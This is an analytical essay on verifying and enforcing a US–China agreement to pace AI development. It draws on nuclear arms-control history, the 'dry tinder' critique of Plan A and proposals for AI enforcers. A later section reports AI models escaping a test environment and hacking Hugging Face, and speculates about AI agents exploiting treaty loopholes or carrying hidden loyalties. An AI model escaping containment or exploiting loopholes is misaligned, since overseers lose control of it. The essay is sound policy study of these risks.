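Two companies had begun trials on real AI hardware by late 2026. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat it. The red team has the final say over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid Computing sells verification technology, so it might otherwise choose tests that its products would pass.

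Neither trial comes close to treaty conditions. In a cooperative laboratory, no government is trying to run an extra cable to the rack, and neither company has to protect a rival power's secrets. The engineers also do not yet know which rule they are building for. Amodo Design gives three examples of claims that a site might have to prove: that its chips run only finished models, that it is serving a particular model that passed its safety tests, or that a training run follows the agreed code and data. Some tools would help with all three, but others would suit only one, and the firm wants governments and AI companies to say which they need most.

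Money is probably a smaller obstacle than time. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, a small team could demonstrate the paper's gateway. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo estimates that the verification hardware for his plan would cost single-digit billions of dollars, comparable to the $7 billion of hardware in xAI's Colossus in early 2025. Yet participants at a workshop on AI verification in Berkeley described the field as tiny and short of both funding and skilled people. They also found hardly anyone in mainland China working on verification for treaties. If that doesn't change, Chinese negotiators may be asked to accept equipment that only Americans and Europeans have tried to break.

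Political support grew during 2026. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up the development of verification technology now. They are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want governments to be able to agree to slow it if they need to. This is a sound reason to fund the research early, because the tools take time to build and governments don't have to use them once they exist.

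### Inspections that reveal too much

A state may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply. As Daley recounts, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. A state must reveal enough for its rival to see that it is complying, but the same access may expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. If the verifier needs more access than the inspected state can safely allow, the two cannot agree on any level of inspection.

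The size of the gap depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, stay in one place and look like little else, so satellites can count them. But a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines it closely may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI data centres between these cases. They are large industrial sites with visible power supplies, but one cluster may serve chatbot users, military planners and intelligence analysts on the same day.

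The tools that are ready first tend to require the most physical access. Without trustworthy taps, inspectors checking whether a running site is training a model may have to enter the halls, read the logs and question the staff. They could learn where the site's bottlenecks are, how quickly the state can assemble computing power and which buildings support its military. The register of chips would carry a similar risk, because listing where every large cluster is would help a rival choose targets for sabotage or bombing. A mature system of taps and recomputation would reveal much less, since little more than hashes and verdicts would leave the site. The parties would therefore have to tolerate the deepest intrusion in the first years, when they had the least experience of each other's conduct. Switching chips off is an exception, because it is easy to check and reveals fairly little, but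 it means giving up whatever the chips were doing.

Better monitoring technology does not always ease the trade-off, because it can reduce both the access a verifier needs and the access the inspected state is willing to give. Even a series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images, hiring records and published research. The inspected state must also consider what a rival's future AI systems might infer from data it hands over today. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears such inferences restricts its data, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and domestic critics use that doubt to demand deeper access.

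Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the finding on compliance can be separated from everything else, and so that the inspected state can check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. He calls this filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that it can be done across a whole inspection system facing a hostile state. Filterability also would not stop intelligence agencies from combining the official reports with information they gathered by other means.

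### Thirty years of checking nuclear tests

For nuclear test bans, this trade-off changed as the instruments improved. Inspections on Soviet soil would have given the Americans opportunities to spy, which is one reason the two sides struggled to agree on whether to allow three or seven a year. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by banning only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, which each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

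That partial ban was worth having, since it greatly reduced radioactive fallout. It did not stop the arms race, because the United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand underground tests. An AI agreement that covered only easily checked activities might have a similar result. If it limited only large training runs, for instance, developers could put more effort into getting new abilities from finished models.

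In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. American officials later said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, and the treaty remained unratified. Their estimates were uncertain partly because seismic waves lose less energy in the rock beneath the main Soviet test site than beneath Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger from a distance than an American one of the same size.

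The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed this uncertainty. In August, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They compared seismic readings with a method that uses a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the crushing shows how powerful the explosion was. The method is accurate but intrusive, because the foreign team must work near the weapon and the cable could pick up other signals from the explosion. Rules the two sides completed in 1990 allowed the host to fit equipment that blocked such signals, an early example of what Daley calls filterability. The treaty took effect that December.

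Scientists were also working out how to monitor a ban on all nuclear tests long before governments were ready to sign one. The international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out methods for a worldwide monitoring network. Negotiators adopted much of its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The planned network has 337 stations and laboratories to detect radioactive traces and vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, though no inspector visited the test site.

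By then instruments could do much of what the inspectors of 1963 had been meant to do, but the political dispute continued. Opponents of a full ban had long pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was a real danger, although how easily a state could do it depended on the rock, the cost of digging and the other traces the test would leave. Daley uses the episode to illustrate the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's argument that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable standards but doesn't determine which one to adopt. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

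The most useful lesson for AI is that rivals can test their instruments together before they agree on the rules. Amodo Design cites as models the 1988 experiment and Project Vela, an American programme begun in 1959 to develop ways to detect nuclear tests. Daley recommends short cycles of testing, starting if necessary with separate or unofficial exercises, because an AI agreement could not wait two decades for its technical groundwork. Research on AI verification is still young, and Amodo Design dates its start to a 2020 paper by researchers from industry, universities and think tanks.

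The comparison is much weaker as evidence that remote monitoring will one day replace inspections. An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the tester wants it to, but a training run in a data centre sends out no comparable signal that distinguishes it from other computing. The best proposed instruments would have to sit inside the rival's building. Better taps could reduce what the inspected state reveals, but the verifier would still depend on that state's cooperation. Both nuclear powers could also accept limits because neither expected more testing to bring lasting dominance, whereas a government might expect a lead in AI to bring it.

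### Why a later breakdown could be more dangerous

Verification may be needed before the tools for it are ready. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median forecast is for AI systems to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that an intelligence explosion now looked likely in 2027. If that is right, and the monitoring equipment isn't ready until mid-2027 or mid-2028, governments would have little or no time to install it. They would have longer if AI progress is slower, but since nobody can be sure which forecast is right, a plan that works only with mature tools is risky.

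The danger would remain even if states reached an agreement in time, because Plan A lets the stock of chips grow while it holds back progress in software. A critic who is otherwise sympathetic to the plan compares this growing stock to dry tinder. If the deal broke down, a state could use all that hardware to run an intelligence explosion much faster than it could have at the start of the agreement.

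The critic's calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates. Total compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and roughly another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion k times faster, one that would have taken a year with the original stock would take 365 / kⁿ days after n tenfold increases. The critic uses a k of about 5. The table also shows results for 3.5 and 8, the ends of the range the AI Futures Project gave when it estimated how much a chip shortage would slow a covert project.

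| Start of the breakdown | Growth in compute | k = 3.5 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 30 days | 15 days | 6 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 2.4 days | 14 hours | 2 hours |

The shortest times are hard to believe, because the formula leaves out delays from research steps that must happen in sequence. As one reader objected, an experiment that takes a week to give a result will still take a week however many chips the researchers own. But even a breakout of a few weeks would leave little time for the diplomatic exchanges that arms-control agreements usually allow, and the five days that the MIRI draft gives an accused state to explain itself could be a large part of that time.

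With k at 5, the time available to detect a violation and respond would shrink by a factor of about three each year from 2030 to 2033, and more slowly after that. Verification would have to speed up at the same rate just to stay as useful as it was at the start. Sampling might be fast enough. If half the work at a site were illicit, ten random checks would have a 99.9 per cent chance of exposing it, and a facility making 10,000 checks a day would need less than two minutes for them. People would take far longer to rule out a fault, agree on what had happened and decide what to do, so the critic suggests that highly reliable AI systems might have to make the final decision.

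Software could make the problem worse. Companies would have to publish even the algorithms that participating governments judged too dangerous to use, so a state that abandoned the agreement could start using them almost at once. The number of countries and companies with enough chips to exploit these algorithms would also rise during the 2030s, so the verifier would have more sites to watch and less time.

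The AI Futures Project knew about this problem when it published the plan, and its main answer is deterrence. The United States and China would each place nearly all their data centres where the other could quickly destroy them, and the chips would stop working unless the rival kept sending permission. The project also prefers growth in hardware to growth in software, because with plenty of chips, developers can build very large models that reason in readable text, which people can examine for signs of danger. Progress through software may instead lead to smaller models that reason in numbers nobody can read. The critic accepts that this is a major advantage of hardware growth.

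Hidden chips also become a smaller share of the total as licensed hardware grows. Suppose a covert project holds 1.5 per cent of the original stock and cannot add to it. After a 10,000-fold expansion, its share would be 0.00015 per cent. Its chips could still do everything they could do before, and more if it copied better algorithms, but the licensed companies would have far greater resources to stay ahead or build defences. The main danger would then be that owners misuse chips the inspectors already know about.

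The critic leans towards the opposite approach of halting AI chip production and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. If the agreement then broke down, the resulting intelligence explosion would be slower, and governments could still choose to expand the hardware later. To keep the new algorithms from helping covert projects, the critic proposes tighter security and software that runs well only on very large systems or on the licensed companies' own hardware. Neither the critic nor, apparently, the AI Futures Project is sure which approach is safer. If governments do let the hardware grow, they could make each increase depend on a rehearsal in which inspectors detect a staged violation and switch off the chips in the time they would have with the larger stock.

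## What happens after a violation is found

A state could still come out ahead after inspectors proved it had cheated. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were then arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé thought they should also ask how they would respond to one, because even near-certain detection would not deter a state that expected to discourage, evade or withstand the response.

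Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already distinguished military responses that only restore the position that would have existed without the agreement from those that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé expected little from restoration alone because a violator gains if it escapes detection and, if caught, ends up no worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé called this "heads you lose, tails we're even". L in the deterrence condition given earlier is then zero, so no detector can satisfy the condition.

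To deter cheating, the injured state must threaten to leave the violator worse off, but carrying out that threat would hurt the injured state too. Iklé wrote of a "double sacrifice", meaning higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race. A government considering cheating will therefore ask whether the other side would really follow through.

### From an anomaly to a finding

Suppose the network taps at a declared data centre record two days of unexplained traffic. The cause could be a faulty device, an unusual but lawful job or a covert training run. The case would normally go through four stages before anyone responded, and a powerful state could delay it at each one.

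| Stage | Who decides | How a great power can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The accused state and whoever raised the question | Answer late or incompletely |
| Challenge inspection | A state that makes the request, and the accused state, which has to open its gates | Put pressure on the accuser, or refuse entry |
| Finding | A board of member states, or each government for itself | Win over votes, or dispute the evidence |
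| Response | The UN Security Council, the treaty's own council or individual states | Use a veto, ignore the sanctions or threaten retaliation |

Governments often seek clarification in private. The SALT I agreements of 1972 set up a Standing Consultative Commission in which American and Soviet officials could raise doubts about compliance. A body like this is useful when both sides want to clear up a misunderstanding, but it has no judge to rule on a dispute.

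If the explanation is unconvincing, another state may be able to demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it chooses. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member this right. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, so no single country can veto it. Yet no member used the right in the convention's first 25 years.

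Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used the Alva Myrdal Centre's data to study compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties for *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* They say that states don't request formal challenge inspections when the violator has a great-power patron. They give no figures for this, and patronage can't be the whole explanation, because nobody challenged states without patrons either. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, may face an inspection in return, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

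One proposal is to let anomalies in computing data trigger an inspection automatically, which would remove a political obstacle because no government would have to make the accusation. It would also make false alarms more disruptive, since each one would send inspectors to a compliant site. The suspected state could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

Next, somebody has to decide what the evidence proves. In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which can declare a state non-compliant and refer it to the Security Council. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI inspectors would face a harder question. A chemical inspector only has to establish whether sarin is present, because the nerve gas has no civilian use, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. People qualified to do that are expensive to hire. Senior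 engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000.

Findings are also harder to dismiss as political when the inspectors work for a neutral secretariat, but 95 per cent of the bilateral mechanisms in the data rely on the parties' own inspectors. If the United States and China followed that precedent, each would judge the other's compliance, as they already would under the MIRI draft when they disagree.

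Other governments might not believe either of them. Roberts describes how the United States lost credibility with its allies over "yellow rain", and again when the Clinton administration failed to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was making weapons. He adds that allies may find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to join in punishing a violator. Network taps could help because a third country could repeat the comparison between a stored record and its hash, but that comparison could not establish what an ambiguous experiment was for.

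### Choosing a response

Roberts observes that few states volunteer to punish a breach that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. More countries might unite against a covert AI project if they believed it endangered everyone, but they would have to keep believing this while the evidence was disputed.

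The main responses differ in how quickly they work and how much damage they do. The ratings below are rough judgements and assume the violation is a secret training run by a major power.

| Response | Speed | Credibility | Can the parties reverse it? | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the violation | Days, if chips are available | High, because the responder gains too | Only partly, since the new models remain | High |
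| Withdrawal from the agreement | Often months of notice | High | Yes, but they may have to negotiate again | Moderate |
| Cutting off chips and equipment | Months to years | Moderate, because suppliers lose sales | Yes | Moderate |
| Economic sanctions | Months to years | Depends on trade and allies | Yes | Low to moderate |
| Sabotage or military attack | Hours to weeks, if prepared | Uncertain against a nuclear power | Rarely | High |
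| Mutually assured compute destruction | Minutes to days, by design | Doubtful, because the responder loses its own chips | Only by rebuilding | High, though the design tries to reduce it |

Matching is the easiest threat to believe and the one that best fits Iklé's description of restoration. But it may leave the injured state worse than "even", because that state would start behind. If it discovered a covert run after 30 days and took 10 more to start its own, it would be 40 days behind a rival of equal speed. It would also be joining the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

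A chip embargo does not affect chips the violator already has. The 2,000 diverted H100s in the earlier example would finish their run in six days, long before the violator needed replacements. An embargo is more useful against a project that needs years. It would also work better against China than against the United States, because American, Taiwanese and Dutch companies control much of the supply chain, though China could respond by restricting rare-earth exports, as it did during the trade dispute of 2025.

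Iklé expected sanctions to have more effect on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also doubted that governments would sustain the sanctions, because the injured country might care more about other policies.

A government can sabotage a violator's AI project without a vote by other countries. Proposals range from secretly degrading a training run to missile strikes on data centres, and some supporters think the fear of sabotage already restrains the leading AI powers. But a secret attack does little to warn other potential violators, an open one could start a war, and either could fail to destroy a model if its owner has stored a copy elsewhere. Quick responses are generally the hardest to undo, so a government with doubtful evidence is likely to choose a slow one.

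### Three nuclear cases

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The inspectors' samples indicated several operations. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two undisclosed sites that it suspected held waste from the plutonium separation. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board declared North Korea non-compliant within weeks, but the Security Council, with China abstaining, only called on the country to reconsider its withdrawal.

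Pressure and bargaining achieved more. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said sanctions were instrumental in changing the North Korean leadership's decisions. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test, more than 13 years after the board's finding. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

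Detection worked in this case, and the eight-year freeze was a substantial achievement. But a similar delay in responding to an AI project could last longer than the whole contest.

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal tried to remove two of these obstacles. They set a 24-day limit on disputes over access to suspicious sites. They also devised a "snapback", under which UN sanctions would return 30 days after a participant complained to the Security Council, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

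The design worked in theory, but the United States left the deal in 2018 while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its separate safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites nine days after that. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer account for its stock of highly enriched uranium. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August. The sanctions formally returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

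An automatic penalty can therefore avoid a veto but still depend on other countries to carry it out. It also gives a state little protection against a partner that withdraws from the agreement without cause. The bombing was fast, but it left the inspectors knowing less than before.

New START shows what happens when the violator is a great power. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The State Department declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023. The next month Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded in kind by withholding data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. It offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia did not.

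No outside body could rule on the dispute. American officials reported no large breach of the limits, but their confidence fell as the data grew older. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The American response was proportionate, easy to reverse and unlikely to start a war, but it gave Russia almost no reason to change course, because a state that has already decided to do without inspections loses little when its rival ends them too.

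### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A aims for a penalty that is fast and severe but avoids the bloodshed of a missile attack. Kokotajlo describes the approach in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026. Each country would make new chips depend on the rival's permission and build its new data centres where the rival could seize them. The United States might build in Mongolia, for instance, and China in Canada. Kokotajlo expects that staff would wreck their own chips rather than let the other side capture them.

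The aim is to return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal. Each would expect to lose its own new chips if it destroyed the other's. Kokotajlo considers this expected loss useful because it should stop a government from threatening to destroy the other's chips in a dispute over tariffs.

Fear of retaliation may stop a government from punishing a violation at all. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the critique behind the earlier figures on a faster intelligence explosion, points out that this fear would discourage a state in Plan A from punishing the violator, whereas in nuclear deterrence it discourages a state from attacking first.

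A simple condition shows when punishment would make sense. Suppose a government believes there is a chance b that the violation will end in a disaster costing it D, and a chance r that destroying the chips would prevent it. If C is the cost of losing its own chips, it should act only when

brD > C.

If b is 0.1 and r is 0.5, the disaster has to be more than 20 times as bad as losing the chips, or more than 200 times as bad if b is only 0.01. A government that expected conquest or extinction might still act. But C would rise each year as the economy came to depend on AI, and r would fall if the violator had time to copy its models to another site.

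Forethought thinks a delay of several days could make enforcement fail, because the violator might finish its project, disable the shutdown mechanism or send troops to defend the buildings. The punisher would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, since the violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. Nvidia successfully lobbied against American export controls, and Forethought expects enforcement to meet stronger resistance than those controls did.

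The penalty would also weaken China relative to the United States. Plan A expects the United States to have 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 per cent. Each would keep reserve chips out of the other's reach, in proportion to its holdings before the deal, when the United States had 80 per cent and China 8. Destroying all other chips would therefore reduce China's computing power from about half of America's to a tenth. Because China would become relatively weaker by punishing American cheating, the threat is less believable against the United States than against China.

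Kokotajlo accepts that the threat could fail. He imagines an American president who favours AI and trusts a company's claim that it can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments doubt the claim but think things will probably be fine, so they do not destroy the data centres. He considers even this safer than an unrestricted race, because researchers would have had several more years to study the risks. That is a reasonable defence of the plan as a whole, but his scenario also implies that the penalty is weakest when the evidence is ambiguous, which is when a violator would be most likely to test it.

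### Who decides what is dangerous

The plan gives governments a lot of information and an extreme penalty, but no agreed procedure for settling disputes short of that penalty. This is the main complaint in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique. It quotes an episode from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators are alarmed. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban, provided the United States adopts one too.

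The critic objects that international agreements are supposed to replace such contests of strength with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does. A government would be unlikely to make its economy vulnerable to a rival without knowing how the two would settle a disagreement. The critic adds that radar can show that missiles are in the air, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be only the conflicting opinions of a panel of experts.

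A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The team thought openness and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure could keep governments from signing.

The critic is right that the plan needs more procedure, although the Iran case suggests that a great power will not always follow it. An agreement could still settle what happens during a dispute without appointing an international judge. The MIRI draft does this by requiring operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot confirm. A similar rule in Plan A would suspend a disputed experiment for a fixed period, so that the side wanting to continue would not benefit from delay.

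Other critics worry about the people who read the evidence. One essay on Plan A notes that in the possible failures the project itself lists, the instruments mostly work, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve weak safety arguments, and leaders explain the warnings away. Kokotajlo agrees with much of this and told 80,000 Hours that poor decisions by regulators are his team's "number one concern".

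He proposes publishing the research activity of the large data centres as it happens. Rival companies would have a reason to expose a dangerous experiment, much as opposing lawyers expose weaknesses in each other's cases. He adds that anyone who finds the remaining risk unacceptable should prefer to halt development altogether. Publication would make evidence harder to hide, but rivals would also have a reason to exaggerate, and someone would still have to decide whether a violation had occurred.

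### AI systems as enforcers

If human leaders might hesitate, one option is to take the decision away from them. Under the Forethought suggestion mentioned earlier, AI systems would bomb the data centres without human approval, so a potential violator could no longer hope that a president would hesitate. But if such a system had a 1 per cent chance each year of acting on a false alarm, it would have almost a 10 per cent chance of destroying the data centres by mistake within a decade.

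*Freeing Thucydides*, an online essay that describes itself as speculative, makes a broader case. Its title refers to the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. The essay starts from the political scientist James Fearon's observation that rivals almost always have a settlement they would both prefer to war. They may fight anyway because neither can be sure the other will keep its promises once the balance of power changes. Within a country, courts and police make contracts believable by punishing those who break them. Rival powers have never trusted any institution with enough force to hold them to their agreements.

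The essay proposes that AI systems could fill this role. Two governments would give a system control of weapons and a fixed set of rules to follow, and it would carry out the agreed response whoever was in office. Neither government could easily break its promise, so each could rely on the other's. Humans would not have to work out the details. According to the essay, it is only necessary that the AI systems can construct such a deal and that the humans trust them.

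Those two conditions imply several others. The system would have to follow its rules in situations that nobody had tested, and resist both governments' attempts to manipulate it. It would need unfalsified data from the monitors. Each side would also have to know that the other had not trained a hidden loyalty into it. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that inspecting a model's weights does not show how it will behave, and that someone could subtly sabotage even a jointly trained system. It suggests that advanced AI systems might examine one another, or that the parties might keep the weights in joint custody. It also argues that the parties need only enough trust to make the deal better than the alternative, such as a preventive war.

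The last point is persuasive for governments that already see war as likely, but giving weapons to an untrustworthy system could be worse than having no agreement. The behaviour of current AI systems gives little reassurance. Kokotajlo cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Treaty-Following AI* also warns that AI agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty, whether or not their government told them to. An enforcer that applied the text literally might allow this.

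One reader of *Freeing Thucydides* thought rising stakes could push rivals into war before they reached a settlement. The essay warns that a deal would favour whoever held power when the parties made it. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could make their rule permanent.

Plan A also suggests that lie detection could help. In its scenario, reliable tests for AI systems arrive in 2037, and tests for humans make international agreements more stable. A government could offer its senior officials for questioning about secret projects, and would need a good excuse to refuse. This would help with the hardest task in verification, finding undeclared sites, because officials know about sites that inspectors have missed. One reviewer of the plan thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that reliable lie detection will arrive in time.

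Even an excellent test would show only what a person believes. A leader could keep most officials ignorant of a covert project, and they would pass. So would a minister who sincerely thought a dangerous experiment was safe. Some honest officials would fail. If 300 of them took a test with a false accusation rate of 1 per cent, and the errors were independent, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one false accusation. The two governments would then return to the clarification stage and argue about the reliability of the testing machine, which one of them had probably built.

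## Why weak early enforcement can keep an agreement from starting

Lie detectors, AI enforcers and well-rehearsed inspections would help an agreement that had already lasted some years. A government deciding whether to sign would have to get through the first years without them. One reviewer of Plan A wrote in July 2026 that AI enforcement abilities will be "pretty weak" when the plan needs the deal to start, though they should grow significantly later. The reviewer meant enforcement by AI systems, as *Freeing Thucydides* proposes, but network taps, recomputation and experienced inspectors would also be at their weakest in the first years. The worry can be set out as an argument with four premises:

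1. A state will hold back its AI development only if it expects its rivals to hold back too.
2. The means of detecting and answering a violation are weakest when the agreement begins.
3. A state that cheats in that period may gain a lead that lasts.
4. Stronger enforcement later cannot protect a state that has already lost.

If all four are true, governments may refuse to sign a deal that they would all keep once it was a few years old.

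Some evidence suggests that one side's restraint depends on the other's. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite James Morrow's study of how well states obeyed the laws of war in 48 conflicts between 1900 and 1991. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." Vice President JD Vance expressed a similar concern about AI. Asked whether the United States would pause frontier development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, quote his answer as an example of the "assurance dilemma", the difficulty of knowing whether an adversary will keep its word. They add that AI could do so much damage that a penalty imposed afterwards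 would be useless.

### The commitment problem

Two states can want the same agreement and still be unable to make it, because neither can bind itself to keep its promise once it would gain by breaking it. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* illustrates this commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep the peace through tit-for-tat, answering every betrayal in kind, but that fails here because the betrayed gunslinger would be dead and unable to retaliate.

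Fearon's model of preventive war shows how a shift in power creates the same problem. Suppose states A and B are dividing an income of 1 a year. Each values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. B has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 20 per cent chance from next year. The winner takes everything, and fighting costs B 1.

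If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, war will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to it, so A will then be able to demand 90 per cent of the income every year. Even if A gives B all the income in the first year to keep the peace, B gets 1 that year and the equivalent of 0.9 from later years, a total of 1.9, so it attacks. A permanent split of 45 per cent for B, worth 4.5 to it, and 55 per cent for A would leave both better off than fighting. They can't agree to this because nobody could make A keep to the split once it was stronger. Better intelligence would not help, because neither side has misjudged the other.

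Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds a common cause behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over territory that affects future bargaining. In each case, a large, rapid shift in power can make a settlement impossible to guarantee. Advanced AI might produce such a shift. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state builds superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

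The terms of an AI agreement could themselves shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to press for more. The American government would have a similar reason to hesitate before sharing its companies' best algorithms with China, as Plan A requires.

Friedman makes this kind of objection to Plan A. He argues that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken a rule, but gives neither state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also doubts that the two sides could agree on terms, because Washington would find it hard to let Chinese companies catch up and Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. By his account, the AI Futures Project itself estimates about a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse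 or become seriously impaired within ten years, or roughly 6 per cent a year if the risk were constant.

Verification can reduce the commitment problem, because a state has less reason to break a promise if the others would probably find out and could take away the gain. Friedman goes too far when he says that verification has no effect on the problem, but he is right that even perfect enforcement can't make terms acceptable to a side that dislikes them.

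### A gap in the first two years

Enforcement that improves every year can still be too weak at the start to deter cheating. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, pq, the chance of timely detection and an effective response, must exceed 0.5 when the gain from cheating equals the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that pq is 0.2 in the agreement's first year, 0.4 in the second, 0.7 in the third and 0.9 in the fourth. The agreement then cannot deter a one-year violation until its third year.

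A covert project that starts immediately and needs one year has an 80 per cent chance of success. A project that needs four years also has to survive the much stronger checks in years three and four. If its chances each year are independent, its chance of getting through all four is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 1.4 per cent.

| Length of a project that starts in year one | Chance of defeat if the years are independent | Chance of defeat if only the strongest year counts |
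|---|---|---|
| One year | 20% | 20% |
| Two years | 52% | 40% |
| Three years | 86% | 70% |
| Four years | 99% | 90% |

The last column covers the case where a hiding method keeps working until the inspectors improve. The one-year project fits in the gap on either assumption, and the four-year project fits on neither. Whether the two-year project fits depends on how much the inspectors learn from repeat inspections.

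The expected improvement also affects when a state would cheat. If the gain and the loss are both 1, a one-year project is worth 0.6 in year one, 0.2 in year two and −0.4 in year three. A government that would have preferred to watch its rival for a while therefore has a reason to cheat at once. If pq stayed at 0.4, it could put off the decision. A published timetable for better monitoring could thus concentrate cheating in the first year, and the rival would know this when deciding whether to sign.

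### When joining is worth the risk

Suppose racing is worth 0 to a state and mutual restraint is worth 10. If the state complies while its rival cheats successfully, the outcome is worth −30. Let c be the chance of that happening. Joining is then worth

10(1 − c) − 30c,

which is above zero only when c is below 25 per cent.

In the first year of the previous example, four out of five attempts to cheat succeed. If a failed attempt does no harm, the state should join only if it thinks the chance that its rival will try is below about 31 per cent. That limit rises to 42 per cent with the second year's enforcement and to 83 per cent with the third year's. With the fourth year's enforcement, only one attempt in ten would succeed, so the state should join even if it is certain that its rival will try. Two governments could therefore both refuse the first-year agreement even though both would sign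 the agreement it would have become by the fourth year.

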